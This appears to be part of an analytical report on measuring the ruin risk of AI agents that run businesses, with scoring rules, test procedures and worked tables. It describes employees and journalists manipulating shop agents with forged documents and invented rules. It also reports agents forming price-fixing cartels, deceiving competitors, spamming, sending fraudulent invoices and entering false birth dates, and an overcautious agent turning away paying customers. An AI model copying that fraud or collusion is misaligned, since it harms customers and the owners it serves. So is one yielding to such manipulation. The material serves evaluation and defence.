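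The published Arena results don't show how often this happens. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 the highest average balance, at $11,182. That exactly matches the model's average on the leaderboard for runs without rivals, so it is probably the same figure rather than a result against competitors.

Rivals may also change which agent looks best. Claude Opus 4.7's average without rivals is 45% higher than GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.5 beat it in the Arena, according to Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*. The article's source is a post by Sam Altman, chief executive of GPT-5.5's maker, OpenAI. Results also depend on whether the rivals compete or cooperate. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in an earlier Arena test. An agent that survives because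 its rivals agree to keep prices high could fail if one of them breaks the agreement. Evaluators should therefore test an agent against several sets of rivals, as CEO Arena did.

*CEO-Bench* has the clearest experiment on competitor strength. Its competitor is a set of rules, not another agent, and it raises the quality that customers expect. Part of the increase follows a fixed schedule. The rest responds to the agent, raising expectations by

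*u* × *I*

where *I* is the total improvement the agent has made to its product and *u* is a random number between 0.2 and 0.5. If the agent has improved quality by 10 points, a response raises expectations by 2 to 5 points. The competitor is slower to catch up with improvements aimed at particular groups of customers.

The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, with *u* set to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then with only the fixed schedule, and finally with no competitor. Weaker competition generally made the task easier, and removing the competitor made it much easier.

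These results are cash curves and don't include ruin rates. With the competitor at full strength, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in one of three runs, but the comparison uses only the best run, which ended with $38,166. That probably understates the competitor's effect, unless the curves for the other settings also show best runs. The competitor also doesn't respond to the agent's cash balance, whereas a real rival might cut prices when the agent can least afford it. Still, the design is good, and 30 runs at each setting would give a curve of ruin probability against competitor strength.

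### Customers who tried to break the agent

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose suppliers, set prices and talked to customers through Slack, a workplace chat service. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items, but the employees talked it into giving them many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube.

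The agent also failed to learn from these losses. It was offering a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, and one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. The agent announced a plan to eliminate discount codes but was offering them again within days, so an opponent could use the same trick on such an agent repeatedly.

Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, collect payment before ordering, and keep records on its customers. Its instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic found the agent much better at dealing with honest customers, but still easy for hostile testers to exploit. For example, it was ready to sign a contract fixing the price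 of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts.

Anthropic also gave the agent a manager, a second AI agent acting as chief executive. After that, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite the manager.

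One likely reason is that both agents used the same underlying model, and a second agent gives much less protection when it has the same weaknesses as the first. Suppose a hostile message has a 1% chance of fooling the shopkeeper, and the manager checks every decision. If the manager's mistakes are independent and equally rare, the chance that at least one of 200 such messages fools both is 2%. If the manager instead accepts half of the messages that fool the shopkeeper, the chance is 63%.

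The improvement between the two phases is also hard to interpret because employees grew tired of pressing the agent for deals, and some moved on to other tricks. The drop in discounts could reflect a stronger agent, fewer attempts, or both. Anthropic then extended the test to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where staff had not lost interest.

The Journal's Joanna Stern described the result in an article that To Vima republished. The first version of the agent, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One sent it more than 140 messages over several hours and persuaded it to hold a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another invented a company rule, and the agent cut all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than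 $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the AI manager. For a while it turned down requests for lower prices. Then the journalist who had sent the 140 messages came back with forged company documents, both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals as its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, filled up. If they are right, short test conversations would miss this weakness. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions ordinary users get, so the kiosk's losses may overstate the risk for a standard product.

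### Opponents or bad management

The Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 also struggled, but mostly without anyone trying to cheat it. An agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, hires the staff and manages the stock, while human baristas make the coffee. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first orders, which included 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Futurism's *Google Gemini runs entire coffee shop* also lists thousands of rubber gloves.

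*The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget of over $21,000. Much of the $16,000 spent went on one-time setup costs, so bad decisions can't account for all of it. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, which left nothing for wages, rent or coffee. The café was still open, so somebody was probably covering its losses, and a business with such a backer has no clear point at which it is ruined.

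To separate the two kinds of loss, an evaluator can ask whether the loss would have happened even if everyone had dealt honestly with the agent. The café would still have wasted money on the eggs and tomatoes, but the newsroom kiosk would probably have kept most of its stock.

Project Vend's first phase is harder to classify. The agent turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Nobody tricked it into either mistake. But its steepest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. Anthropic's first report attributes this to the agent quoting prices without doing any research, while the second says mischievous employees goaded it into selling at a loss. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, an entry in a database of AI incidents,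 attributes the losses in both the office and the newsroom to manipulation, which fits the newsroom much better than the office.

A simulator can estimate how much hostile counterparties add to the probability of ruin by running each seed twice, once with hostile counterparties and once with honest ones. Suppose that, out of 100 seeds, the agent fails in both versions on three, only in the hostile version on nine, and only in the honest version on one. (The last case is possible because an agent that loses money to a fraud early on may become more careful.) The probability of ruin is then about 12% with hostile counterparties and 4% with honest ones, a difference of about eight percentage points.

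The two causes also interact. An agent that has wasted most of its cash on eggs can't absorb a fraud it would otherwise have survived. Better ordering would prevent some of the ruin that seems to come from opponents.

An evaluator can't rerun a real business's year with honest customers. They can, however, use the records to identify the losses that opponents caused, add those back, and check whether the balance would still have reached zero. This estimate is rough, because an agent with more money might have made different decisions.

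### A test procedure

It means little to say that an agent survives hostile suppliers without saying what the suppliers could do. An evaluator could use these steps:

1. Set the opponent's budget, including the money it can spend and the computing it can use.
2. Decide what it knows, such as the agent's balance, its instructions, or records of earlier runs.
3. Limit the number of messages it can send in each run.
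4. Let it practise against the agent on separate seeds, then stop it from carrying anything new from one run to the next.
5. Measure ruin on fresh seeds, with different shares of hostile counterparties, including none.
6. Plot ruin probability against that share, with a separate line for each amount of practice.

The opponent should practice before the measured runs because real opponents learn between attempts, as the journalist with the forged documents did. But it should not keep learning from one measured run to the next. If it did, it would be stronger in run 30 than in run 1, so the runs would not be independent and their average would not describe any particular opponent. The opponent should still be free to adapt within a run.

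The runs also need honest counterparties. An agent that refuses every offer can't be cheated, but it has nothing to sell and will eventually run out of money. Runs without hostile counterparties show whether the agent's suspicion is itself a cause of ruin.

The table shows hypothetical results for an agent that receives 200 messages a year and has a 3% probability of ruin without opponents. One successful deception closes the business. The new opponent succeeds with 0.1% of its messages and the practised one with 1%.

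| Share of messages that are hostile | Ruin probability, new opponent | Ruin probability, practised opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 5% | 4% | 12% |
| 20% | 7% | 35% |
| 50% | 12% | 64% |
| 100% | 21% | 87% |

The agent looks fairly safe against the new opponent, even when one message in five is hostile. A single test at that setting would not reveal the 35% ruin probability the agent faces once the opponent has had practice.

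The table has nine settings, since the first row is the same for both opponents. Running each setting 30 times would take 270 runs and cost about $18,000 at CEO-Bench's lower price of $67 a run, plus the cost of the opponent's computing. Thirty runs per setting are enough to show the shape of the curve, but not to distinguish a 4% probability of ruin from a 7% one.

Testing single messages takes fewer resources than testing full runs. The evaluator can send one hostile message from each of many saved states and record whether it works. Some of these states should come from late in long runs, in case the agent becomes easier to fool as its context fills up. Substantial risk can remain even if no message succeeds. If 1,000 independent messages all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 0.3% per message, which still allows a 45% chance of at least one success in 200 messages.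 Bringing that chance below 1% would take about 60,000 messages without a success.

### Counterparties that believe anything

Simulated counterparties can also be too easy to persuade. CEO-Bench makes this objection to the Vending-Bench simulations, in which a language model plays the suppliers and can reward an agent's unrealistic promises. For instance, an agent might get a discount by promising to order ten times as much next month, and then never place the order. A real wholesaler would probably ask for a deposit. Gullible suppliers reduce the agent's costs, so its measured probability of ruin is too low. Dishonest suppliers may also be too easy to defeat, if the model that plays them gives up a fraud as soon as the agent complains.

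CEO-Bench avoids most of this problem by using explicit rules for almost all outcomes. Its ordinary customers subscribe if the product is good enough for the price, whatever the agent promises them. But fixed rules can't produce new tricks, which the journalists were good at inventing.

A reasonable compromise is to have a language model write the supplier's messages while ordinary software enforces the supplier's lowest price, stock and credit terms. To check whether the supplier is gullible, the evaluator can have two scripted buyers place the same order, with one also making promises it can't keep. If that buyer regularly gets a better price, the supplier is too easy to deceive, and the agent's results are probably inflated.

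A few runs against human opponents would provide a further check. Anthropic says it ran a real shop partly because of the limits of simulation. But each of its shops was a single run, so they are more useful for finding tricks to add to a simulator than for estimating the probability of ruin.

### The worst opponent or a realistic mix

An evaluator who has tested an agent against many opponents could report its probability of ruin against the most dangerous opponent, or against a mix similar to what the agent will face in use.

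The probability of ruin against the worst opponent found shows whether somebody determined could ruin the agent. It is the right figure to use when strangers can contact the agent freely and have a lot to gain. It should be reported with the amount of effort spent searching for opponents, because a longer search might find a stronger one.

The evaluator should also retest the chosen opponent on new seeds. Suppose ten opponents each have a 10% chance of ruining the agent in any run, and each plays 30 runs. The one that happens to do best will, on average, have ruined the agent in about 19% of its runs. A fresh set of runs would bring the estimate back to about 10%.

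Testing against a realistic mix of counterparties shows how often the agent would fail in ordinary use, which an owner needs to know when deciding how much capital to provide. For example, if 2% of businesses meet a determined attacker who ruins them 60% of the time, and the rest have a 3% probability of ruin, the overall probability is 4.1%. But nobody knows the true share of businesses that will meet such an attacker, and it can change quickly. If somebody publishes a trick that works and 20% of businesses then face it, the overall probability rises to 14.4%, even though the agent hasn't changed. A curve showing the probability of ruin at each share of hostile counterparties is therefore more useful than either number alone, because readers can apply their own estimate of that share and revise it later.

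Project Vend and the newsroom kiosk were closer to the worst case than to a realistic mix of customers, because their customers were trying to break the agent. But those customers mostly wanted snacks and amusement, and a criminal who stood to gain thousands of dollars might send far more than 140 messages.

An owner of many agents has a further reason to care about the worst opponent. If 100 shops each have a 4% chance of ruin each year and their failures are unrelated, about four will close in a typical year, and profits from the others can cover the loss. If all the shops run the same model and their only risk of ruin is a trick that works on every copy, all 100 will close together in one year out of 25 and none will close in the other years.

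## Choosing a score that rewards neither recklessness nor inaction

An agent that never orders stock or signs a contract rarely goes bankrupt if it has few bills. If an evaluator ranks agents only by ruin probability, doing nothing is therefore close to the best strategy. Ranking them by average profit can also reward inaction. In a test with real businesses in December 2026, the agent with the best average profit had sold nothing.

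### The winner that sold nothing

Andon Labs ran this test, MMM-Bench (*Make Me a Million-Bench*), with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Each model thought up and ran five businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that every business started with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and ran for 77 hours from November 30. The models had to deliver within 24 hours and could not approach strangers with offers.

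| Model | Sales | Mean result | Median result | Worst business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 | −$64 | −$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 | −$134 | −$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 | −$273 | −$311 |

Faisal's averages match the results for individual businesses on Andon Labs' page, which also give the medians and worst results. No business lost much more than half its capital, so all three models would tie on a count of bankruptcies. Claude drops from second place to last if the models are ranked by their worst business instead of their average. The order by average is also uncertain, because the $113 gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's mean and Claude's has a standard error of about $88.

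GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service, filed 21 requests for human help, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Faisal quotes Andon Labs saying that the model won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, this conclusion came more from pessimism than data.

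One of GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses lost only $18, so unavoidable costs were at most $18, and an agent that spent nothing else would have beaten all three models. When every active agent loses money, an idle agent has the best mean, median and worst case, so scoring by average profit doesn't prevent it from ranking first.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. An owner who had to decide whether to open one of these businesses for those 77 hours should have kept the money. But someone who wants to know which model is closest to making a profit would probably choose Claude. It took in $698 and spent about $1,711. Faisal reports that 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640, which is close to breaking even before the cost of delivering the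 extra orders. (None of these figures include the cost of running the models.)

An evaluator can avoid rewarding inaction by including an idle agent in every test as a baseline. If no model beats it, the evaluator should conclude that none is ready to run the business, not that the most passive one is the best. The test should also include the real business's fixed costs. In *Vending-Bench 2*, those costs would eventually put an idle agent out of business, so doing nothing also leads to ruin.

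### Four agents and five scores

Suppose four agents each start with $10,000 and run a business for a year. One does nothing except pay $1,000 in fees.

| Agent | Final cash if it survives | Ruin probability | Mean | Median | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | $9,000 | 0% | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Steady | $14,000 | 1% | $13,860 | $14,000 | $11,200 |
| Bold | $20,000 | 10% | $18,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
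| Reckless | $60,000 | 60% | $24,000 | $0 | $0 |

Let *W* be an agent's final cash, *W*₀ its starting capital, *T* the length of the run and E the average over runs. The main candidates for a score are:

- the mean, E[*W*]
- the median, the value that half of the runs exceed
- CVaR, the average of *W* in the worst 5% of runs
- the highest mean subject to a ruin limit, which means choosing the agent with the largest E[*W*] among those whose ruin probability is at most some ε, such as 2%
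- the long-run growth rate, E[ln(*W*/*W*₀)]/*T*

Each of the four agents ranks first on at least one of these scores. Reckless has the highest mean, because a few very good runs outweigh the 60% that end in ruin. Bold has the highest median, which would stay the same if its ruin probability rose from 10% to 49%. Steady has the highest CVaR and the highest mean under a 2% ruin limit. Idle has the highest growth rate, because the other three each have some chance of finishing with nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so they all get the lowest possible score.

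CVaR looks good here, but it depends heavily on the share of runs it covers. If it covers the worst 1% instead of the worst 5%, Steady's CVaR falls from $11,200 to $0, and Idle ranks first. CVaR also leaves out the results of all other runs. If Steady made $50,000 instead of $14,000 in the best half of its runs, its 5% CVaR wouldn't change.

The ruin limit is the easiest of these rules to explain to an owner, and it gives an agent a reason to earn money once it is safe enough. Its weakness is the sharp cutoff. An agent with a ruin probability of 1.9% passes and one with 2.1% fails, no matter how much more the second earns. Telling them apart would take tens of thousands of runs. Agents that pass also get no credit for becoming safer.

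A smoother version subtracts a price for ruin from the mean:

score = E[*W*] − *C* × (ruin probability)

*C* is what ruin costs the owner beyond the money already missing from *W*, such as lost reputation or future earnings. Reckless has the highest score if *C* is below $12,000, Bold from there to $46,000, Steady from $46,000 to $486,000, and Idle above that. The score in this version has no sudden drop. An owner who finds it hard to give an exact value for *C* may still be sure that it is between $50,000 and $200,000, which is enough to choose Steady.

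### Growth, the Kelly rule and ergodicity

The growth rate does badly in this example, but there is a strong case for using it when an agent reinvests everything it earns. Suppose an agent repeatedly bets all its wealth on a fair coin. Heads raises its wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. Its mean wealth grows by 5% a round, since 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so its typical wealth falls by 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

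In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of its money a gambler should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. If the agent stakes a share *f* on each toss and keeps the rest, its growth rate per round is

½ ln(1 + 0.5*f*) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4*f*)

This is highest at *f* = 25%.

| Share staked each round | Mean after 100 rounds, from $100 | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
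| 0% | $100 | $100 |
| 25% (Kelly) | $346 | $186 |
| 50% | $1,181 | $100 |
| 100% | $13,150 | $0.52 |

An evaluator who compared only the means would pick the agent that stakes everything, although 86% of its runs finish with less than $100. The agent that stakes half takes far more risk than the Kelly agent, but its typical run does not grow.

The Kelly rule doesn't cap the probability of ruin, though. An agent that stakes a fixed share of its money never reaches exactly zero, but a real business closes well before that. A Kelly agent has just under a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting money. Staking half as much cuts that chance to about 0.1% and keeps about three-quarters of the growth rate, which seems much better for a business that has to pay rent.

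The physicist Ole Peters used this kind of bet in 2019 to argue that economics has a basic flaw. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time in one long run equals its average across many runs at one moment. Wealth in the coin game isn't ergodic, because the average across gamblers rises while almost every gambler eventually goes broke. Peters argued that a person lives through only one sequence of events and should therefore maximise growth over time. On this view, much of what economists call risk aversion is a sensible response to compounding.

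Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in 2020 that Peters had misdescribed the standard theory. Expected utility theory weights each outcome by its probability and by how much the person values it. It doesn't assume ergodicity, and it applies even to a decision made only once. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth will follow the Kelly rule, so the theory includes that rule as one case, but other people may reasonably want more or less risk.

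Both sides accept the arithmetic of the coin game but disagree about whether it settles how much risk a person should take. The reply seems right for an evaluator, because an owner's circumstances matter as well as the dynamics of the business. A vending machine that sells the same drinks every week adds to its cash instead of multiplying it, and an owner who withdraws the profits never gets the compounding that Peters' argument depends on.

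The four agents show how much the owner's circumstances can matter. Suppose the score is the average logarithm of the owner's total wealth, including savings outside the business.

| Owner's other savings | Best agent by average log wealth |
|---|---|
| $0 | Idle |
| $100 | Steady |
| $20,000 | Bold |
| $50,000 | Reckless |

An evaluator who uses a logarithmic score therefore still has to ask who bears the loss, and the answer depends on what other assets the owner has. Leaving those assets out of the score means assuming that every owner has only this business.

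### Four CEO-Bench models under different scores

*CEO-Bench* gives exact final cash only for each model's best run, so some of the figures below are ranges. A bankrupt run counts as zero.

| Model | Best run | Mean | Median | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | $4.2–8.4 million | $0–12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | $3.8 million | $0 | 2 of 3 |
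| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | $0.12–0.37 million | $0–0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.04 million | $0.01–0.04 million | $0–0.04 million | 0 of 3 |

The models rank in the table's order by both best run and mean. By median, GPT-5.6 Sol drops from second to last. By fewest bankruptcies, Qwen and Kimi tie for first, followed by Claude and then GPT-5.6 Sol. Ranking only the models with no observed bankruptcies by mean puts Qwen first and Kimi second. None of the four would pass a rule that required good evidence of a ruin probability below 5%, because three runs without a bankruptcy are too few to show that.

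Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol have growth rates of minus infinity, but it would be odd to call Qwen the better manager, since its best run lost 63% of the starting $1 million. At the observed bankruptcy rates, Qwen would beat Claude only if ruin cost the owner at least $11.5 million on top of the lost cash, and would beat GPT-5.6 Sol only if it cost at least $5.1 million. Few owners of a $1 million company would put the cost that high, so the mean gives the more sensible ranking here.

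The comparison also lacks an idle agent. The simulated company starts with no customers and pays for computing capacity every day, so an idle agent would lose some money, but perhaps less than Qwen did. Only three of the sixteen models finished above $1 million even in their best run. Running an idle agent would show how many of the other thirteen would have done better by doing nothing.

### How a bankruptcy rule changes behaviour

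The scoring rule can also influence what an agent does, if the agent knows the rule. If every bankrupt run scores zero, an agent with $100 left gets the same score whether it loses $100 or $100,000.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, worked out the consequences. In their model an agent has a budget *b*, and every action produces a gain or loss *R*. If a loss is larger than the budget, the budget goes to zero and the process stops. From the agent's point of view the result of an action is therefore

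max(−*b*, *R*)

They call this limited liability. In their example, an AI assistant has one answer left to give and a budget of 10, which represents a user's patience.

| Action | Possible results | True mean | Mean with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

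The agent picks the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for whoever has to bear the whole loss. It is maximising its expected total, and the cap means that only 10 of the 100 units it could lose are counted, so it makes this choice without any preference for risk.

An agent with many steps left also has future earnings to protect, which has the opposite effect. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the two effects produce three kinds of behaviour. An agent with a large budget takes the action with the highest true mean. With a small budget and a long time to go, it takes the action most likely to avoid ruin. With a small budget near the end, it gambles. In one of their computed examples, extending the horizon from 100 to 200 steps stopped the agent from choosing the risky action.

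A larger penalty wouldn't change the agent's choice. If the worst result in the table were −1,000 instead of −100, the agent would still lose only 10. Raising the value of the safe result from +1 to above 9 would change the choice, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues could guarantee such a fix only when the agent has two actions with no possible results in common. Many real decisions don't meet that condition.

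An evaluator can also subtract unpaid debts from the final score, so that a shop that closes owing $20,000 scores −$20,000. If the agent's instructions explain this rule, the agent no longer gains from the cap on losses.

The model assumes an agent that plans perfectly and knows the odds, so it shows what a bankruptcy rule rewards, not what a language model will do. Grok 4.20's last-minute gamble in YC-Bench fits the prediction, but it is a single case. The bankruptcies in the 2025 slot-machine experiments came from bad decisions and can't be explained by limited liability. The language models could never lose more than they held, and every bet lost money on average, so an agent maximising its expected money would have staked nothing.

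To separate the two causes, an evaluator could restart an agent with very little cash, sometimes with one week left and sometimes with six months, and offer it a choice between a small certain profit and a gamble that could lose far more than its balance. An agent that gambles only when one week is left is responding to the cap, and a better scoring rule or a hidden end date should help. An agent that gambles in both cases judges risk poorly, and changing the score probably won't fix that.

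### When misconduct pays

An agent under pressure to earn can also break the rules. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes seven agents that each got $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many e-mails that its service providers blocked them, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

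Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. If strangers had paid even a tenth of them, Qwen would have made about $1,200 from $300 and won easily on the mean, the median of its own runs, or any cash-based measure of survival. In the same test, one agent chose to sleep for over 40 hours straight. A score that counts only money would have ranked Qwen first despite the fraud, and the sleeping agent near the top.

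An earlier trial had similar problems. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent ran a small phone-app business for 24 hours and was told to grow it as much as possible. It gained five users but earned no revenue, and according to the account's full title, it lied, spammed and lost $447. Its cash fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was probably the cost of running the model.

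In simulated businesses, too, a profit figure may not show how the agent made the money. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its Vending-Bench runs, according to Distill Intelligence, a site that collects company news. Claude Opus 4.6 also fixed prices, and Claude World, an unofficial site, reports that the model deceived others and exploited desperate competitors. The site adds that the model probably knew it was in a simulation and may have behaved differently as a result. Andon Labs was not particularly worried by the behaviour, but saw a wider question about models trained to achieve goals rather than to be helpful assistants. The mean balances on Andon Labs' leaderboard don't show which runs involved a cartel.

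In MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date because it would be a false statement about identity. Both models had the same goal and rules, so an evaluator can't assume that pressure to earn affects every model equally.

There is a case for counting a profitable run that breaks the law as survival. Ruin is about whether the business can continue, many real companies pay a fine and carry on, and legality is often disputed. Counting illegal runs as ruin would also make the ruin probability harder to interpret, because a reader couldn't tell whether a careful agent had gone broke through bad luck or a dishonest one had made a profit illegally.

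On the other hand, a simulator usually has no police, courts or banks that close accounts. A run with false invoices survives partly because the simulator leaves out the events that would have ended it. Qwen's blocked e-mails show that such events can occur within days in a real business. The threat of a fine may not deter an agent with $300, since it can't lose more than it has.

It seems best to record ruin and misconduct separately, and to count a violation as ruin when it would probably have closed the real business. A false birth date wouldn't, but thousands of dollars in fraudulent invoices easily could. The evaluator should decide which kinds of violation count as ruin before looking at the results, and report the probability of ruin with and without them.

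Runs with serious violations should stay in the average. Suppose an agent makes an honest profit in 80 of 100 runs and commits fraud in the other 20, when its cash is running out. Dropping those 20 would leave a perfect record, even though the agent was running out of cash in a fifth of its runs. Counting the gains from fraud as zero keeps those runs in the average without rewarding the fraud.

### How often failures happen and how bad they are

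Rabanser and colleagues, whose overall reliability score leaves out safety, measure safety with two numbers. Compliance is the share of tasks in which an agent breaks no rule. Harm severity covers only the tasks with a violation, giving a weight of 0.25 to a minor one, 0.5 to a medium one and 1 to a serious one. They also combine the two:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

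The combined score can hide how serious an agent's violations are. An agent that commits a minor violation in 20% of tasks scores 0.95, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 5% of tasks. An owner needs the separate rates of minor and serious violations to tell these agents apart, because the first might need better instructions, while the second might need its access to the bank account removed.

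Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and measured safety on customer-service tasks involving refunds and bookings. The newest models broke rules much less often. Most violations were minor or moderate, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Serious violations were rare, but the researchers argue that even infrequent ones could rule out using the models where the stakes are high. The evidence is limited because another language model judged the violations and only 26 of the customer-service tasks had reliable answers.

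For a business, the equivalent numbers are the probability of ruin and the debts left at ruin. Two agents might each fail in 5% of runs, one leaving $200 of unpaid bills and the other $50,000. Dollars measure this difference better than weights do. A scale that stops at 1 treats a serious violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, while one real loss can be thousands of times as large as another.

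Their measure of consistency needs similar care. It equals (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task in which the agent succeeds. An agent that goes bankrupt every time therefore scores 1, the same as an agent that never does. Consistency is useful to report because it makes an agent easier to predict, but it can't replace the ruin probability.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a trial, and stricter ones for agents that work without human review. They also warn that developers can improve a score without fixing the failures behind it. This is another reason to publish separate results for ruin, debts, profit and misconduct, since it is harder to look good on all four at once.

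### A model report for one agent

A report on an imaginary agent that runs an online shop might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Set-up | $10,000 starting capital, 12 months, fixed model and software versions, computing costs charged to the agent |
| Ruin line | rent or suppliers unpaid for more than 10 days |
| Runs | 200, each on a new seed |
| Ruin | 8 runs, or 4% (95% interval 2% to 8%), 5 of them in the first three months |
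| Debts left at ruin | $2,400 on average, $9,100 at most |
| Final cash minus unpaid debts | mean $16,200, median $16,800 |
| Serious violations | 12 runs, or 6%, including 2 that ended in ruin |
| Ruin or a serious violation | 18 runs, or 9% (5% to 14%) |
| Ruin with 5% hostile counterparties | 12 of 100 runs, or 12% (6% to 20%) |
| Restarts with $1,000 and one month left | 9 of 40 runs risked more than the available cash |
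| Idle agent | mean $7,000, no ruins |
| Simple ordering rule on the same 200 seeds | mean $15,000, 3 ruins, or 1.5% (0.3% to 4%) |
| Events not simulated | frozen bank account, lawsuits, loss of the web host |

The agent is clearly better than doing nothing, but its advantage over the simple rule is only about $1,200 a year. The agent was ruined eight times and the rule three, though a difference that large would arise about 22% of the time between equally risky agents if their runs were independent. If the difference is real, the extra 2.5 percentage points of risk would cost an owner who loses $100,000 from ruin about $2,500 a year on average, so that owner should prefer the rule.

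The table has no overall score because the owner's choice depends on figures the evaluator doesn't have, such as the cost of ruin. The owner can calculate one from the table. The table also shows that the agent's dishonesty is a bigger problem than its bankruptcies, since 10 of the 192 surviving runs involved a serious violation and only 8 of the 200 runs ended in ruin.

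## Using the estimate to set capital, spending limits and insurance

An owner who has an estimated ruin probability still has to decide how much money to give the agent, when a human should step in, and which losses to insure.

### How much capital to provide

To find the right amount of capital, an evaluator can give the agent far more money than it needs during testing and record how far its cash falls below the starting level in each run. An agent whose cash never falls more than $2,000 below the start would have survived with $2,000.

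Suppose an evaluator measures the shortfall in each of 200 one-year runs, and the owner will tolerate a 5% chance of ruin. If the eleventh-largest shortfall is $3,100, only the ten runs with larger shortfalls, or 5% of the 200, would have failed with $3,100 of capital.

Those 200 runs may have been lucky. To allow for this, the evaluator can use the fifth-largest shortfall instead, which might be $4,600. This rule provides enough capital for the 5% target about 97% of the time. With 59 runs, the evaluator would need to use the largest shortfall to be 95% confident of meeting the target, and with fewer runs even the largest wouldn't give that confidence. The extra capital allows only for sampling error, not for events missing from the simulator.

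An agent with plenty of money may also order more boldly than one with $4,600. The evaluator should therefore run the agent again with $4,600, on new seeds, and count the runs that end in ruin.

The cost of capital can help the owner decide what probability of ruin to tolerate. Increasing the agent's capital from $3,100 to $4,600 lowers the estimated probability from 5% to 2%. If money costs the owner 10% a year, the extra $1,500 costs $150 a year, which is worth paying if ruin would cost the owner more than about $5,000.

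### When a human takes over

A stop-loss is a cash level at which the agent has to stop and a human takes over. It should cover the bills during the handover plus the most the agent can lose before it is stopped. For example, suppose a shop's bills come to $100 a day, a human needs three days to take over, and the agent can make two payments a day of up to $300 each. The stop-loss should then be at least $2,100. If the payment system blocks the agent as soon as cash falls to the stop-loss, only one last payment can get through, and $600 is enough.

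Spending limits have to be enforced outside the agent, because the agent might ignore an instruction to stop. *AgentBank* (Xiang et al., 2026) describes a bank for AI agents that enforces the owner's spending limits through programs on a blockchain.

A stop-loss also changes what the evaluator measures. The $500 agent from the insurance example has a 6.6% chance of ever going bankrupt. The table assumes that a human who takes over always prevents bankruptcy, perhaps by closing the shop and paying its debts.

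| Human takes over below | Chance of a takeover | Chance of bankruptcy | Stopped agents that would have recovered |
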